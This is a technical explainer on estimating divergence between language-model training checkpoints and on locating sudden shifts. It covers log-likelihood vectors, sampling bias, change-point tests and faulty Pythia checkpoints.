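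Generating text is slow because the network has to run once for every new token. For their Pythia curves, Arnold and colleagues generated 1,536 texts of ten tokens per prompt at every checkpoint, or about 2.2 million tokens per prompt over the run. Each text then has to go through the neighbouring checkpoints for scoring. KL accumulates along a text, so values for ten-token and hundred-token outputs are not comparable.

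### Log-likelihood vectors

Pythia's 154 checkpoints form 11,781 pairs, and sampling separately for each pair would be very expensive. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, found a way to process each model only once. Kishino and colleagues later applied it to checkpoints. It works as follows:

1. Take 10,000 fixed pieces of text. Theirs came from the Pile, the corpus on which Pythia was trained, and averaged 972 bytes.
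2. For each checkpoint, compute the log-probability of every text. These 10,000 numbers are the checkpoint's log-likelihood vector.
3. Raise the lowest 2% of all values to a common floor, so that a few extremely improbable texts don't dominate.
4. Subtract each checkpoint's average over the texts, and then each text's average over the checkpoints. This is double centring.
5. For any two checkpoints, square the difference on each text, average over the texts and divide by two. The result approximates their KL in nats per text.

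With only two checkpoints and four texts, and leaving out the floor, the calculation looks like this:

| Text | Log-probability, checkpoint A | Log-probability, checkpoint B | Difference | Difference minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −700 | −698 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −650 | −651 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | −720 | −715 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | −690 | −688 | 2 | 0 |

The squares in the last column average 4.5, so the estimate is 2.25 nats per text. Dividing by 972 bytes and by $\ln 2$ gives 0.0033 bits per byte. In symbols, the method uses

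$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p_j) \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}_x\left[\ln p_i(x) - \ln p_j(x)\right]$$

with texts $x$ from the corpus. This is the small-change formula for KL again, because the log-ratio of two similar distributions is close to the relative change $u(x)$, whose average is zero.

Subtracting each checkpoint's average removes any uniform improvement from the estimate. In the table, checkpoint B gave the texts a log-probability that was 2 nats higher on average, and the estimate leaves out that improvement. If B had improved by exactly 2 nats on every text, the estimate would be zero. The loss on the same texts shows the average change that centring removes and needs no extra computation, so it makes sense to plot it alongside the estimate.

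The estimate is an average of $N$ numbers, $d_k^2/2$, where $d_k$ is the centred difference on text $k$. Its standard error is therefore the standard deviation of those numbers divided by $\sqrt N$, or

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{4N^2}\sum_{k=1}^{N} d_k^4 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}^2}{N}}$$

For the 410-million-parameter Pythia, Kishino and colleagues report a KL of 0.023 bits per byte between steps 100,000 and 101,000, with a standard error of 0.0004. When they repeated the calculation with a new random sample of 10,000 texts, the pairwise values from the two samples had a correlation of 0.99. The random choice of texts therefore matters little, as long as they come from the same corpus. It remains untested how much the results would change on a different kind of text.

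The standard error doesn't include error from the approximation itself, which assumes that both models are close to the corpus distribution. Oyama and colleagues compared a token-by-token version with exact next-token sums for two versions of Llama 2 and found a correlation of 0.89 across texts. This supports using the method to rank differences, but it is weaker evidence that their absolute sizes are accurate, and the token-by-token version tends to overestimate KL.

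The assumption clearly fails early in training. During Pythia's warm-up, Kishino and colleagues' estimates between consecutive checkpoints mostly exceed 10 bits per byte. An untrained Pythia gives about 50,000 tokens nearly equal probability, so the KL of any later checkpoint from it can't exceed $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits per token, or about 4 bits per byte. Two neighbouring checkpoints from the start of warm-up should be closer than that. One likely cause is that texts contain different numbers of tokens. When every token's probability is rising fast, texts with more tokens gain more log-probability in total, which raises the estimated divergence.

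The method's advantage is that it needs little compute. One graphics card took about 10 minutes to process a model with 7 billion parameters. A Pythia run of that size would take 26 hours, after which all 11,781 comparisons between checkpoints are simple arithmetic. Sometimes fewer texts are enough. *Likelihood Variance as Text Importance for Resampling Texts to Map Language Models* (2025) favours texts on which models disagree most, and reaches about the same error with half as many. For chat models, *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) replaces each text with a prompt and a response, and takes the variance of the response's log-probability given the prompt.

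### Histograms and their false divergence

When a model provides text without probabilities, or the question is about a feature of the text such as word frequencies, the researcher generates $n$ outputs, sorts them into $k$ categories and treats the observed fractions as probabilities. The resulting divergence is too high on average, even when the output distribution has not changed.

To see by how much, let $p$ be the true distribution and $\hat p$ the fractions in the sample. When the two are close,

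$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,p) \approx \frac12\sum_x \frac{(\hat p(x)-p(x))^2}{p(x)}$$

The expected squared error of each fraction is $p(x)(1-p(x))/n$. Putting this in gives

$$E\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\right] \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_x (1-p(x)) = \frac{k-1}{2n}$$

Suppose a researcher generates 10,000 words at every checkpoint and compares their frequencies with an exactly known reference. If the model uses 500 different words at one checkpoint and 2,000 at a later one, the false divergence rises from 0.025 to 0.10 nats. The curve therefore rises by 0.075 nats even if the model matches the reference perfectly at both checkpoints. If the vocabulary grew in a burst, the curve would bend sharply at that point.

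When the reference is another histogram of the same size, the expected KL doubles to $(k-1)/n$, and the expected Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of that. Total variation is affected much more, because positive and negative errors both add to it in full. For $k$ equally likely categories and two samples of $n$ outputs each, its expected value is about $\sqrt{k/(\pi n)}$. If two identical models each produce 10,000 outputs across 1,000 such categories, the expected total variation is about 0.18, out of a maximum of 1, and the expected Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.025 nats.

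Using the same number of samples at every checkpoint is necessary but doesn't solve the problem if $k$ changes. A researcher can subtract $(k-1)/(2n)$, but this formula is unreliable when many words appear only once or not at all. A better check is to generate two batches from the same checkpoint and calculate the divergence between them, since any divergence above zero is false. This check needs to be repeated at several checkpoints because the amount of false divergence depends on the vocabulary at each one. When token probabilities are available, the other procedures avoid this bias.

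### Temperature and greedy decoding

Dividing the logits by the temperature $T$ is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. Suppose a model's two leading answers change places between checkpoints, with the first going from 0.51 to 0.49:

| Temperature | First answer before | First answer after | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
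| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The change in the weights is the same in every row, but low temperatures don't magnify all changes. If the first answer's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.8 at $T=1$, the total variation would be 0.10 at that temperature and almost zero at $T=0.1$, where the first answer would have nearly all the probability both times. A low-temperature curve therefore mostly shows changes where the leading tokens have nearly equal probabilities. $T=1$ is the natural choice for comparing checkpoints because it gives the distribution that training optimizes.

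Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. If a change in the weights moves the logits by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the gap between the top two tokens also moves by about $\varepsilon$, and the choice can switch wherever the gap was smaller than that. The share of switched tokens therefore grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while KL grows as $\varepsilon^2$. This makes the share proportional to the square root of KL, so reducing KL by a factor of 100 reduces the share by only a factor of 10.

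Felicio found that this pattern held approximately across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. At a KL of 0.01 nats per token, between 1.3% and 5.7% of the top choices switched, depending on the model and the text. The share of switches was also close to the total variation at $T=1$, with a median ratio of 1.05, so a researcher can estimate it without greedy decoding.

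Assuming that changes from training behave like changes from compression, consecutive late Pythia checkpoints that diverge by 0.03 nats per token would have different top tokens at roughly 2% to 10% of positions. At a 5% rate, and treating tokens as independent, two greedy answers of twenty tokens would be identical only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). Checking whether greedy outputs match exactly would therefore show large differences even during a period of training when the model was changing very little.

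Ties between the top two tokens also add to the problem, because a tiny numerical difference can then change the output. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, logits can take only coarsely spaced values, and Felicio found exact ties at a median of 1.2% of greedy steps.

Many programs discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which sets their probabilities to zero and can make KL infinite. In the sampling-and-scoring procedure, the texts must come from exactly the distribution whose probabilities go into the formula. If the software generates at temperature 0.7 and scores at temperature 1, the estimate is biased.

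### How large is a large divergence?

Kishino and colleagues used log-likelihood vectors to put many kinds of difference on one scale, after excluding a few faulty or unstable checkpoints. These are the medians, in bits per byte of text:

| Comparison | Median KL |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| Pythia, 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps (after warm-up) | 0.067 |
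| Pythia 410M, different seeds, end of training | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 |
| Pythia, different sizes, end of training | 0.48 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantisation | 0.49 |
| Two random models of the same family | 0.95 |
| Two random models | 2.2 |

A KL divergence of one bit per byte means that a compression program built on the wrong model would need one extra bit for every byte of text. For comparison, the text has an entropy of about 0.71 bits per byte. A jump of 0.1 bits per byte between neighbouring checkpoints late in training would change the outputs about as much as retraining with a different seed.

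The figures for quantisation are less certain. Felicio used exact next-token sums and found a median of 0.108 nats per token for simple 4-bit rounding, or about 0.04 bits per byte at four bytes per token. That is less than a tenth of Kishino and colleagues' 4-bit figure. The two studies used different models, texts and rounding methods, and the vector method may overestimate, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Even the lower figure is more than three times the typical change over 1,000 steps late in training.

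Numerical precision therefore has to stay fixed across all checkpoints. Loading them all in 8-bit would do less harm than switching partway through. Kishino and colleagues found that 8-bit quantisation moved related models in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 among eight Llama 2 models (1 means exactly the same direction), so much of the shift should cancel when comparing two quantised checkpoints.

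The precision of both the calculations and the stored weights matters, and the hardware can matter too. Yang and colleagues ran the same 32-bit KL calculations on a processor and on a graphics card, and 27% of the results differed, though usually not by enough to affect how often they were seriously wrong. If the equipment has to change partway through, scoring one checkpoint on both set-ups shows how large a step the change creates.

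### Image generators

Many image generators, including diffusion models, turn random noise into a picture over many steps. Calculating the exact probability of a finished picture takes a lot of computation or is impossible, so researchers usually compare samples. Comparing individual pixels works poorly because shifting a picture slightly to one side changes nearly all of them. The standard approach is to pass each image through a fixed, separately trained network that converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content.

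The most common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, whose network, Inception, gives 2,048 numbers per image. The researcher calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the embeddings in each set and then treats both sets as normal distributions:

$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, FID reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. FID is zero whenever the feature means and covariances agree, even if the images differ in other ways. A generator could replace one kind of picture with two others that together keep the means and covariances the same, and FID would not detect the change.

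FID also has the same kind of bias as a histogram. For $d$ independent features with variance $\sigma^2$, and two sets of $n$ images from the same generator, the expected distance is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(2d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2}\right)$$

provided that $n$ is much larger than $d$. The $d^2$ term arises because the covariance matrix has about $d^2/2$ separate entries, each with its own sampling error. Ten thousand images produce roughly five times as much false distance as the customary fifty thousand, so a change in sample size partway through a run would create a step. A fixed sample size is only a partial remedy, because the bias also depends on $\sigma^2$. If a generator's images become more varied, the bias rises with them.

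CMMD, an alternative from 2024, avoids both the normal distribution and the bias. It takes its embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are embeddings of two different images from one set, and $y$ and $y'$ come from the other. The function $k(a,b)=e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2s^2}$ is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones. If the two generators are the same, pairs within a set are on average as similar as pairs across sets, so the expected estimate is zero at any sample size. Small samples make the estimate noisier, and sometimes slightly negative, but don't bias it upwards. The researcher has to choose the width $s$, and neither measure can detect a change that doesn't affect the embeddings.

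For models without accessible probabilities, Arnold and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two checkpoints' outputs apart. If it is right 90% of the time on a large, balanced set of new samples, the total variation between the checkpoints is at least about 0.8, because no classifier's expected accuracy can exceed $(1+D_{\mathrm{TV}})/2$. A classifier that does no better than guessing is weaker evidence, because the checkpoints may be identical or the classifier may be poor.

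## Scoring change along the run and locating a shift

All of these procedures compare one pair of checkpoints. To find a shift, a researcher has to repeat the comparison along the whole run and decide which values stand out. The simplest way is to compare each checkpoint with the next, but this can miss a change spread over several checkpoints and will give a large value for a single odd checkpoint. Arnold and colleagues instead pooled several checkpoints on each side of every candidate point. Their 2024 paper was an early example of studying language models with a technique that physicists use to find phase transitions in data.

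### Pooling checkpoints on both sides

The method has five steps:

1. Take checkpoints at equal intervals and choose a number $L$.
2. Pick a candidate point halfway between two neighbouring checkpoints. Average the output distributions of the $L$ checkpoints before it to get $P_{\text{left}}$, and those of the $L$ checkpoints after it to get $P_{\text{right}}$.
3. Generate texts from all $2L$ checkpoints. For each text $x$, calculate the probability that an ideal classifier would give to the side it really came from. For a text from the left, this is $P_{\text{left}}(x)/(P_{\text{left}}(x)+P_{\text{right}}(x))$.
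4. Convert each probability $P$ into a score of $2P-1$, and average the scores over all the texts.
5. Repeat for every candidate point. Local maxima in the resulting curve are the candidate shifts.

The classifier in step 3 needs no training, because the models themselves supply both probabilities. The average in step 4 is the linear score. It is 0 when the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 when every text gives away its origin. If the distributions are small enough to write out in full, no sampling is necessary, and the score simplifies to

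$$D_{\text{lin}} = \frac12\sum_x \frac{\left(P_{\text{left}}(x)-P_{\text{right}}(x)\right)^2}{P_{\text{left}}(x)+P_{\text{right}}(x)}$$

The model that swaps its preference between two words has $P_{\text{left}} = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $P_{\text{right}} = (0.1, 0.9)$. A text from the left is the first word with probability 0.9, in which case the classifier gives the left side a probability of 0.9. Otherwise it is the second word, and the left side gets 0.1. The average score is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times (-0.8) = 0.64$, and it is the same for texts from the right. Total variation for this pair is higher, at 0.80, because it depends only on how often the classifier's best guess is right, not on its confidence.

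Replacing $2P-1$ with $\ln(2P)$ gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Arnold and colleagues preferred the linear score because each text contributes between −1 and 1, which keeps the sampling error low. For small changes, both measures are proportional to the Fisher information, so the choice between them rarely moves a peak.

They first tried the method on a case with a known answer. The prompt was "T is larger than 42. True or False?", with T replaced by different whole numbers, which stood in for the training step. For a chat-tuned Mistral model, the curve was nearly flat except for a clear peak around 42. The untuned models they tried showed no peak, so their answers did not depend on which side of 42 the number was.

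A second prompt consisted of the number alone. All the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia's tokenizer encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 up as two. The output distribution did change abruptly there, but the cause had little to do with what the models knew about numbers. A peak in a training curve can also come from a technical detail rather than from a change in what the model knows.

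### How many checkpoints to pool

The right $L$ depends on how long the change takes. The two-word model gives three simple cases:

| Probability of the first word | Highest score, $L=1$ | Highest score, $L=6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Drops from 0.9 to 0.1 in one gap and stays there | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Falls evenly from 0.9 to 0.1 over five gaps | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Is 0.1 at a single checkpoint and 0.9 at all others | 0.64 | 0.03 |

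With $L=1$, the abrupt, lasting drop and the single odd checkpoint get the same score, and the slower fall scores very low. With $L=6$, the odd checkpoint scores very low, but the slower fall scores nearly two-thirds as much as the abrupt drop. Neither setting alone distinguishes all three cases, so it makes sense to plot both.

A larger $L$ also raises the background score. Under slow, steady drift, the average checkpoint on the left is $L$ gaps from the average checkpoint on the right. The score grows with the square of that distance, so $L=6$ gives up to 36 times the score of $L=1$ without any sudden change. A peak at one value of $L$ is therefore comparable only with other parts of the same curve.

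Scoring is also slower, since each text has to go through more checkpoints, and the curve starts later and ends earlier. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps from step 0, the first candidate point with six checkpoints on its left is step 5,500. One of those six is the untrained model, whose random text is so easy to recognise that the score at step 5,500 would be about 0.09 even if the outputs had not changed after step 1,000.

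### What the method found in Pythia

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to Pythia checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart (the paper calls the steps "epochs"). They used 20 passages of web text as prompts, plus seven very short prompts: an empty one, "0", "1", "I", "You", "?" and "!".

At $L=6$, the average curves for both sets of prompts were high at the start of training and peaked again near step 80,000. The high start is expected because models learn fastest then, and the untrained checkpoint may add to it. The later peak is more interesting because it appears in both sets. At $L=1$, the short prompts had further peaks, but these were single-checkpoint outliers.

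They also scored changes in the model's weights, using a histogram of the attention weights in each layer. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) had reported that the distribution of these weights changed shape rather suddenly at about step 20,000 in every Pythia model examined. Conjecture, an AI safety company, wondered whether the learning-rate warm-up ended there, but Pythia's warm-up had ended long before. Following up on this report, Arnold and colleagues found weight transitions near steps 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000, in different layers, and suggested that the last might be related to the peak in the outputs.

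That link is weak. Steps within 5,000 of one of the four weight transitions make up 28% of the run, so an unrelated output peak would have about a 28% chance of matching one. Weights can also change without much effect on the output. Kishino and colleagues found that late in Pythia's training, the squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the KL divergence between outputs grew much more slowly.

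The finding that has held up best is that different prompts peaked at different times. With only 27 prompts, Arnold and colleagues could do little more than suggest that a model learns different kinds of behaviour at different points. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, have since tested this on a much larger scale. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on each token of a fixed set of texts throughout the run. To each token's loss they fitted an S-shaped curve,

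$$\ell(t) \approx \ell_{\text{after}} + \frac{\Delta}{1+e^{\lambda(t-\tau)}}$$

where $\tau$ is the time at which the token's loss falls fastest, $\Delta$ is the size of the fall and $\lambda$ is its steepness. Most tokens had early values of $\tau$, and progressively fewer had later ones. From these times and a single typical shape for the fall, Wang and colleagues could closely reproduce the slope of the smooth average loss. The example tokens they followed across three separate runs fell at similar times in each, which suggests that the timing depends more on the text than on chance.

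This is good evidence for something like the toy model with a thousand separate jumps, though it doesn't show that every token is learned abruptly. An S-curve always has a midpoint, so the fit produces a value of $\tau$ even for a token whose loss fell slowly. With the pooling method, scoring prompts separately before averaging them keeps shifts at different times from blurring together.

Other researchers have since used different measures and found most transitions very early in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked grammatical accuracy and the similarity of internal activations. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. An OLMo model of the same size changed in stages, at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the whole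 Pythia transition falls within two checkpoint intervals, so Arnold and colleagues could see that a lot changed at the start of training but not when each change happened.

### Change-point tests

The pooling method produces a curve, and any noisy curve has local maxima. It has no built-in rule for which of them to take seriously. Change-point tests do have such a rule, but they usually need the run reduced to one number per checkpoint, such as the divergence from a fixed reference. A common version divides the series $y_1,\dots,y_n$ into segments and minimises

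$$\sum_{\text{segments}}\;\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{segment}} \left(y_t - \bar y_{\text{segment}}\right)^2 + \beta K$$

where $\bar y$ is the segment's mean and $K$ is the number of changes. More segments always fit better, so each change has to reduce the squared error by more than the penalty $\beta$ to be worth including. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes PELT, a fast algorithm that finds the exact minimum for penalties of this kind.

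For the series 1, 1, 2, 1, 5, 6, 5, 5, with $\beta = 6$, the squared error without a change is 33.5. A change after the fourth value reduces the error to 1.5, for a total of 7.5 with the penalty. No other division gives a lower total, so the test correctly places the jump there.

The series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 has no jump. Its squared error is 42 without a change and 10 with a change after the fourth value, and the penalty of 6 for that change brings the total to 16. A second change would raise the total to 16.5, so the test reports exactly one change, in the same place as before. This version of the test assumes that a series consists of flat stretches, so it approximates the steady slope with two of them, split in the middle.

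*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) measures how steeply the accuracy of simple classifiers rises from layer to layer when they read grammatical and other information from a Pythia model's activations. It does this at 19 checkpoints: step 0, then steps that roughly double from 1 to 64,000, then 143,000. For the 410-million-parameter model, PELT found a change at step 256, with the average steepness rising from 39.6 to 66.0. It found none for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, although the values were very erratic.

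The test used the order of the checkpoints and located the change at step 256, the tenth of the 19. A steady rise from one checkpoint to the next would also have put the change in the middle of the list, so the location isn't evidence of a sudden jump, though there may have been one at that step. Ten of the 19 checkpoints come from the first 0.2% of training, so a different choice of checkpoints could have moved the result.

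Different tests can disagree widely on the same data. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained OPT, a model design from Meta, on 100 million words. They saved checkpoints at irregular intervals up to step 30,800 and compared the probabilities the model gave to correct and incorrect sentences, for 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. They then estimated when the two sets of probabilities separated, using a penalised-cost test and a simpler test that picks the point where the averages before and after it differ most.

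For nine contrasts that the model at first got wrong and later got right, the simpler test put the change at step 20,367 on average and the penalised test at step 6,994. For one contrast in verb use, the steps were 30,000 and 8,200. For the other two groups of contrasts, the two tests' averages were within about 1,300 steps of each other.

When a series rises steadily, noise determines where the simpler test locates a shift, which probably explains much of the gap. On the series from 1 to 8, for example, the two averages differ by exactly 4 wherever the split is. Noise matters most near the ends, where one of the averages covers only a few checkpoints. Most of the changes that Manna and colleagues list from this test do fall in the first 2,500 steps or after step 17,000. The usual remedy is to give less weight to splits that leave few checkpoints on one side.

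It is better to fit a slope where one is plausible. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted three connected straight lines to a score for induction heads, one each for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. They took the first bend as the point of emergence. Other researchers have used the steepest point or the first time the score passes a threshold. These definitions can place emergence at quite different points in training for the same curve, since the first bend marks the start of the rise and the steepest point falls within it.

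When locating a shift in an output distribution, the choice of series matters as much as the choice of test. A lasting shift appears as a step in the divergence from a fixed checkpoint, which suits a test for changes in the mean. In the divergence from the previous checkpoint, the same shift appears as a single high value, which the test may miss or report as two changes.

### How checkpoint spacing creates a corner

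The gaps between Pythia's checkpoints double at first and then settle at 1,000 steps. Under steady drift, the KL divergence between neighbours grows with the square of the gap. If the model wandered at random, KL would grow in proportion to the gap, an exponent of 1, and late in the run Kishino and colleagues measured an exponent of only about 0.2. The table gives the KL for each gap, relative to a gap of 1,000 steps:

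| Checkpoints | Gap in steps | Steady drift (exponent 2) | Random wandering (exponent 1) | Late training (exponent 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 and 512 | 256 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 512 and 1,000 | 488 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 and 3,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every column, the curve climbs and then abruptly flattens, although the model changes in the same way throughout. The corner is very sharp with steady drift. It appears at around the time Pythia's warm-up ends and its use of context develops, so a researcher could easily find a plausible explanation for it.

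The actual Pythia curve differs from this. Kishino and colleagues found much higher values during warm-up than afterwards, despite the shorter gaps between checkpoints, and after step 10,000 the values stayed within a narrow range for all model sizes. Change at the start was evidently fast enough to outweigh the effect of spacing. Their method probably exaggerates the early values, but these are clearly higher than the later ones. In a run with a gentler start, or in a later stage where the developers changed how often they saved checkpoints, the spacing could have the larger effect.

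The pooling method has the same problem, so it needs evenly spaced checkpoints. Around step 750, the six Pythia checkpoints on the left would run from step 16 to step 512, and the six on the right from step 1,000 to step 6,000. The right side would cover about ten times as much training as the left. Using only the checkpoints at multiples of 1,000 avoids this but discards all the detail between steps 0 and 1,000.

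### Steps, tokens and logarithms

Even with equal gaps, the choice of time axis can create or hide a bend. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling of the step number takes up the same width, and a 143,000-step run has about 17 doublings after step 1. If a quantity rises by the same amount with each step, half of its rise happens in the last doubling, so the curve looks almost flat for most of the plot and then rises steeply at the end. A quantity that rises by the same amount with each doubling appears to bend sharply on a linear axis, because half of its rise is over by about step 380, in the first 0.3% of the plot.

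Smoothly stretching the axis can remove a bend in the curve, but not a true jump. Hong and Hong stress that their cusps appear on a linear axis, though this rules out only one of several possible artefacts. It is easy to plot the curve on both a linear and a stretched axis, and a feature that is sharp on only one of them should be supported by another argument.

Steps and tokens can even put runs in opposite orders. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models for the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form:

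$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of texts in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each text. The size of the model made no significant difference. With texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for batches of 16 and 780 steps for batches of 512. Which run makes the transition earlier can therefore depend on whether training is measured in steps or tokens. The small-batch run takes far more steps to reach the transition but processes only 46 million tokens, against 407 million for the large-batch run.

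Neither unit measures how far the model has moved. If the optimiser suddenly began to take longer steps, an ordinary change would take fewer steps and look abrupt. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) checks for this in masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. It plots an abrupt change against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the total distance they had travelled. The change was abrupt on every axis, which makes longer steps an unlikely explanation. The same test is useful for any reported shift if the weights are available.

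*A picture of the space of typical learnable tasks* (2022) replaces training time with progress through the space of output distributions. This works well for comparing networks that learn at different speeds, but it would be a poor way to look for sudden shifts, because a model always changes at the same rate when time is measured by the amount of change.

### What happens between two checkpoints

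In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) found a very sharp transition during the training of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They described each document's internal representation with two numbers, which measure how distinct it is from those of other documents and how many directions it varies in. When these numbers are plotted, the deeper layers of fully trained models all fall in one region. Almost none of Pythia's deep-layer states were in that region at step 256 of training, but the great majority were at step 512. Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition.

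Pythia has no checkpoint between those steps, so the data can't show whether the change was a jump in a single step or a smooth rise over as many as 256. Song and colleagues therefore place the boundary only somewhere within the gap. The gap is one doubling among 17 on their logarithmic axis and would be 0.2% of the run on a linear one, so the change was fast relative to the whole of training on either axis.

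Several other early changes fall in or next to the same gap. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each, the formula from Aoyama and colleagues puts the beginning of induction heads at about step 390. Rahbar found a change in the smaller model at step 256, and the divergence between seeds turns sharply at the same step. The close timing doesn't establish that these are all one event, because the studies relied on the same few Pythia checkpoints, and changes a hundred steps apart would look simultaneous. The agreement is also incomplete, because Rahbar found no change point in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the size in which Song and colleagues found their jump.

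In other model families, the whole transition may fall in the gap between checkpoints. The original OLMo's first checkpoint after the start of training is at step 1,000, when the model had already been trained on 4 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues think this is probably too late to catch the formation of induction heads, and they used Pythia because no other public series had checkpoints early enough.

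The divergence between two checkpoints measures only how far apart they are, so it misses any change that reverses between them. For total variation, this distance is a lower bound on the total distance the model moved, which may be much larger. The dip in OLMo 3's arithmetic appeared at only one checkpoint, with normal results 20 billion tokens on either side. It may have lasted for nearly 40 billion tokens or for a tiny fraction of that, and if the developers had saved half as many checkpoints, the dip might have gone unnoticed.

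*A picture of the space of typical learnable tasks* fills the gaps between neighbouring output distributions by interpolating along the shortest path. This is a reasonable way to line up whole runs, but it can't reveal a jump or a detour within a gap, because the shortest path is always smooth.

The only real remedy is to resume training from the checkpoint before the gap and save more often. This requires the saved weights, the optimiser's saved state and the original data order. Even then, the new run may not follow the old one exactly, as OLMo 2's developers found when they repeated the start of its training. If the shift reappears, the extra checkpoints can show how long it takes. If it doesn't, the researcher learns that the shift depends on small differences between runs, but still doesn't know what happened in the original gap.

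## Separating a lasting shift from a faulty checkpoint or an unstable run

Resuming a training run to examine a gap between saved checkpoints takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to check first that the checkpoints around the gap are sound. On a plot, the single-checkpoint peaks that Arnold and colleagues found in Pythia look just like sudden shifts. A damaged checkpoint file or a temporarily unstable run can produce such a peak.

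### Skipping the suspect checkpoint

Suppose the curve peaks around the checkpoint at step 40,000. We can leave that checkpoint out and measure the divergence between steps 39,000 and 41,000. If the outputs have changed permanently, this divergence will be about as large as the peak. If only the checkpoint at 40,000 was odd, the divergence will be close to the usual background level. Arnold and colleagues used this comparison to confirm their outliers.

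In the two-word model from the previous section, suppose the first word has probability 0.9 until step 39,000. A lasting shift changes this to 0.1 from step 40,000 onwards, while a one-off shift changes it to 0.1 at step 40,000 only.

| Point on the curve | Lasting, $L=1$ | One-off, $L=1$ | Lasting, $L=6$ | One-off, $L=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37,500 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 38,500 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
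| 39,500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 40,500 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 41,500 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 39,000 against 41,000 directly | 0.64 | 0 | | |

At $L=1$, a single odd checkpoint produces two adjacent high values, because the outputs move away and then come back. These are easy to mistake for a single peak on a plot of the whole run. At $L=6$, a lasting shift produces a triangular peak with its top at the shift, while a single odd checkpoint produces only a low plateau twelve points wide.

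The direct comparison between the checkpoints before and after the suspect one never gives exactly zero, because training continues between them. The right baseline is the KL between other checkpoints two intervals apart in the same part of the run. Late in Pythia's training, this baseline should be only about 15% higher than the usual KL between adjacent checkpoints, because KL grows slowly with distance there. A partial return is harder to interpret because KL grows roughly with the square of a small movement. If half the movement remains, the comparison will give only about a quarter of the peak's KL.

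A clean return to the earlier distribution doesn't explain why the checkpoint was odd. Arnold and colleagues left open whether their outliers were related to the changes they saw in the weights, but they noticed that very short prompts were more sensitive than passages of web text. A badly damaged file would probably disturb both, so it helps to check how many kinds of prompt show the peak. Healthy checkpoints can also reverse sharply on particular prompts, as OLMo 3 did with sums, so a return alone doesn't justify discarding a checkpoint.

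### A file from the wrong run

The clearest case of a faulty checkpoint is the one saved at step 116,000 of Pythia 1B's training. Kishino and colleagues measured the distance between the weights of neighbouring checkpoints and found two abnormally large values, one on each side of that step. They suspected a saving error and left the checkpoint out of their analysis.

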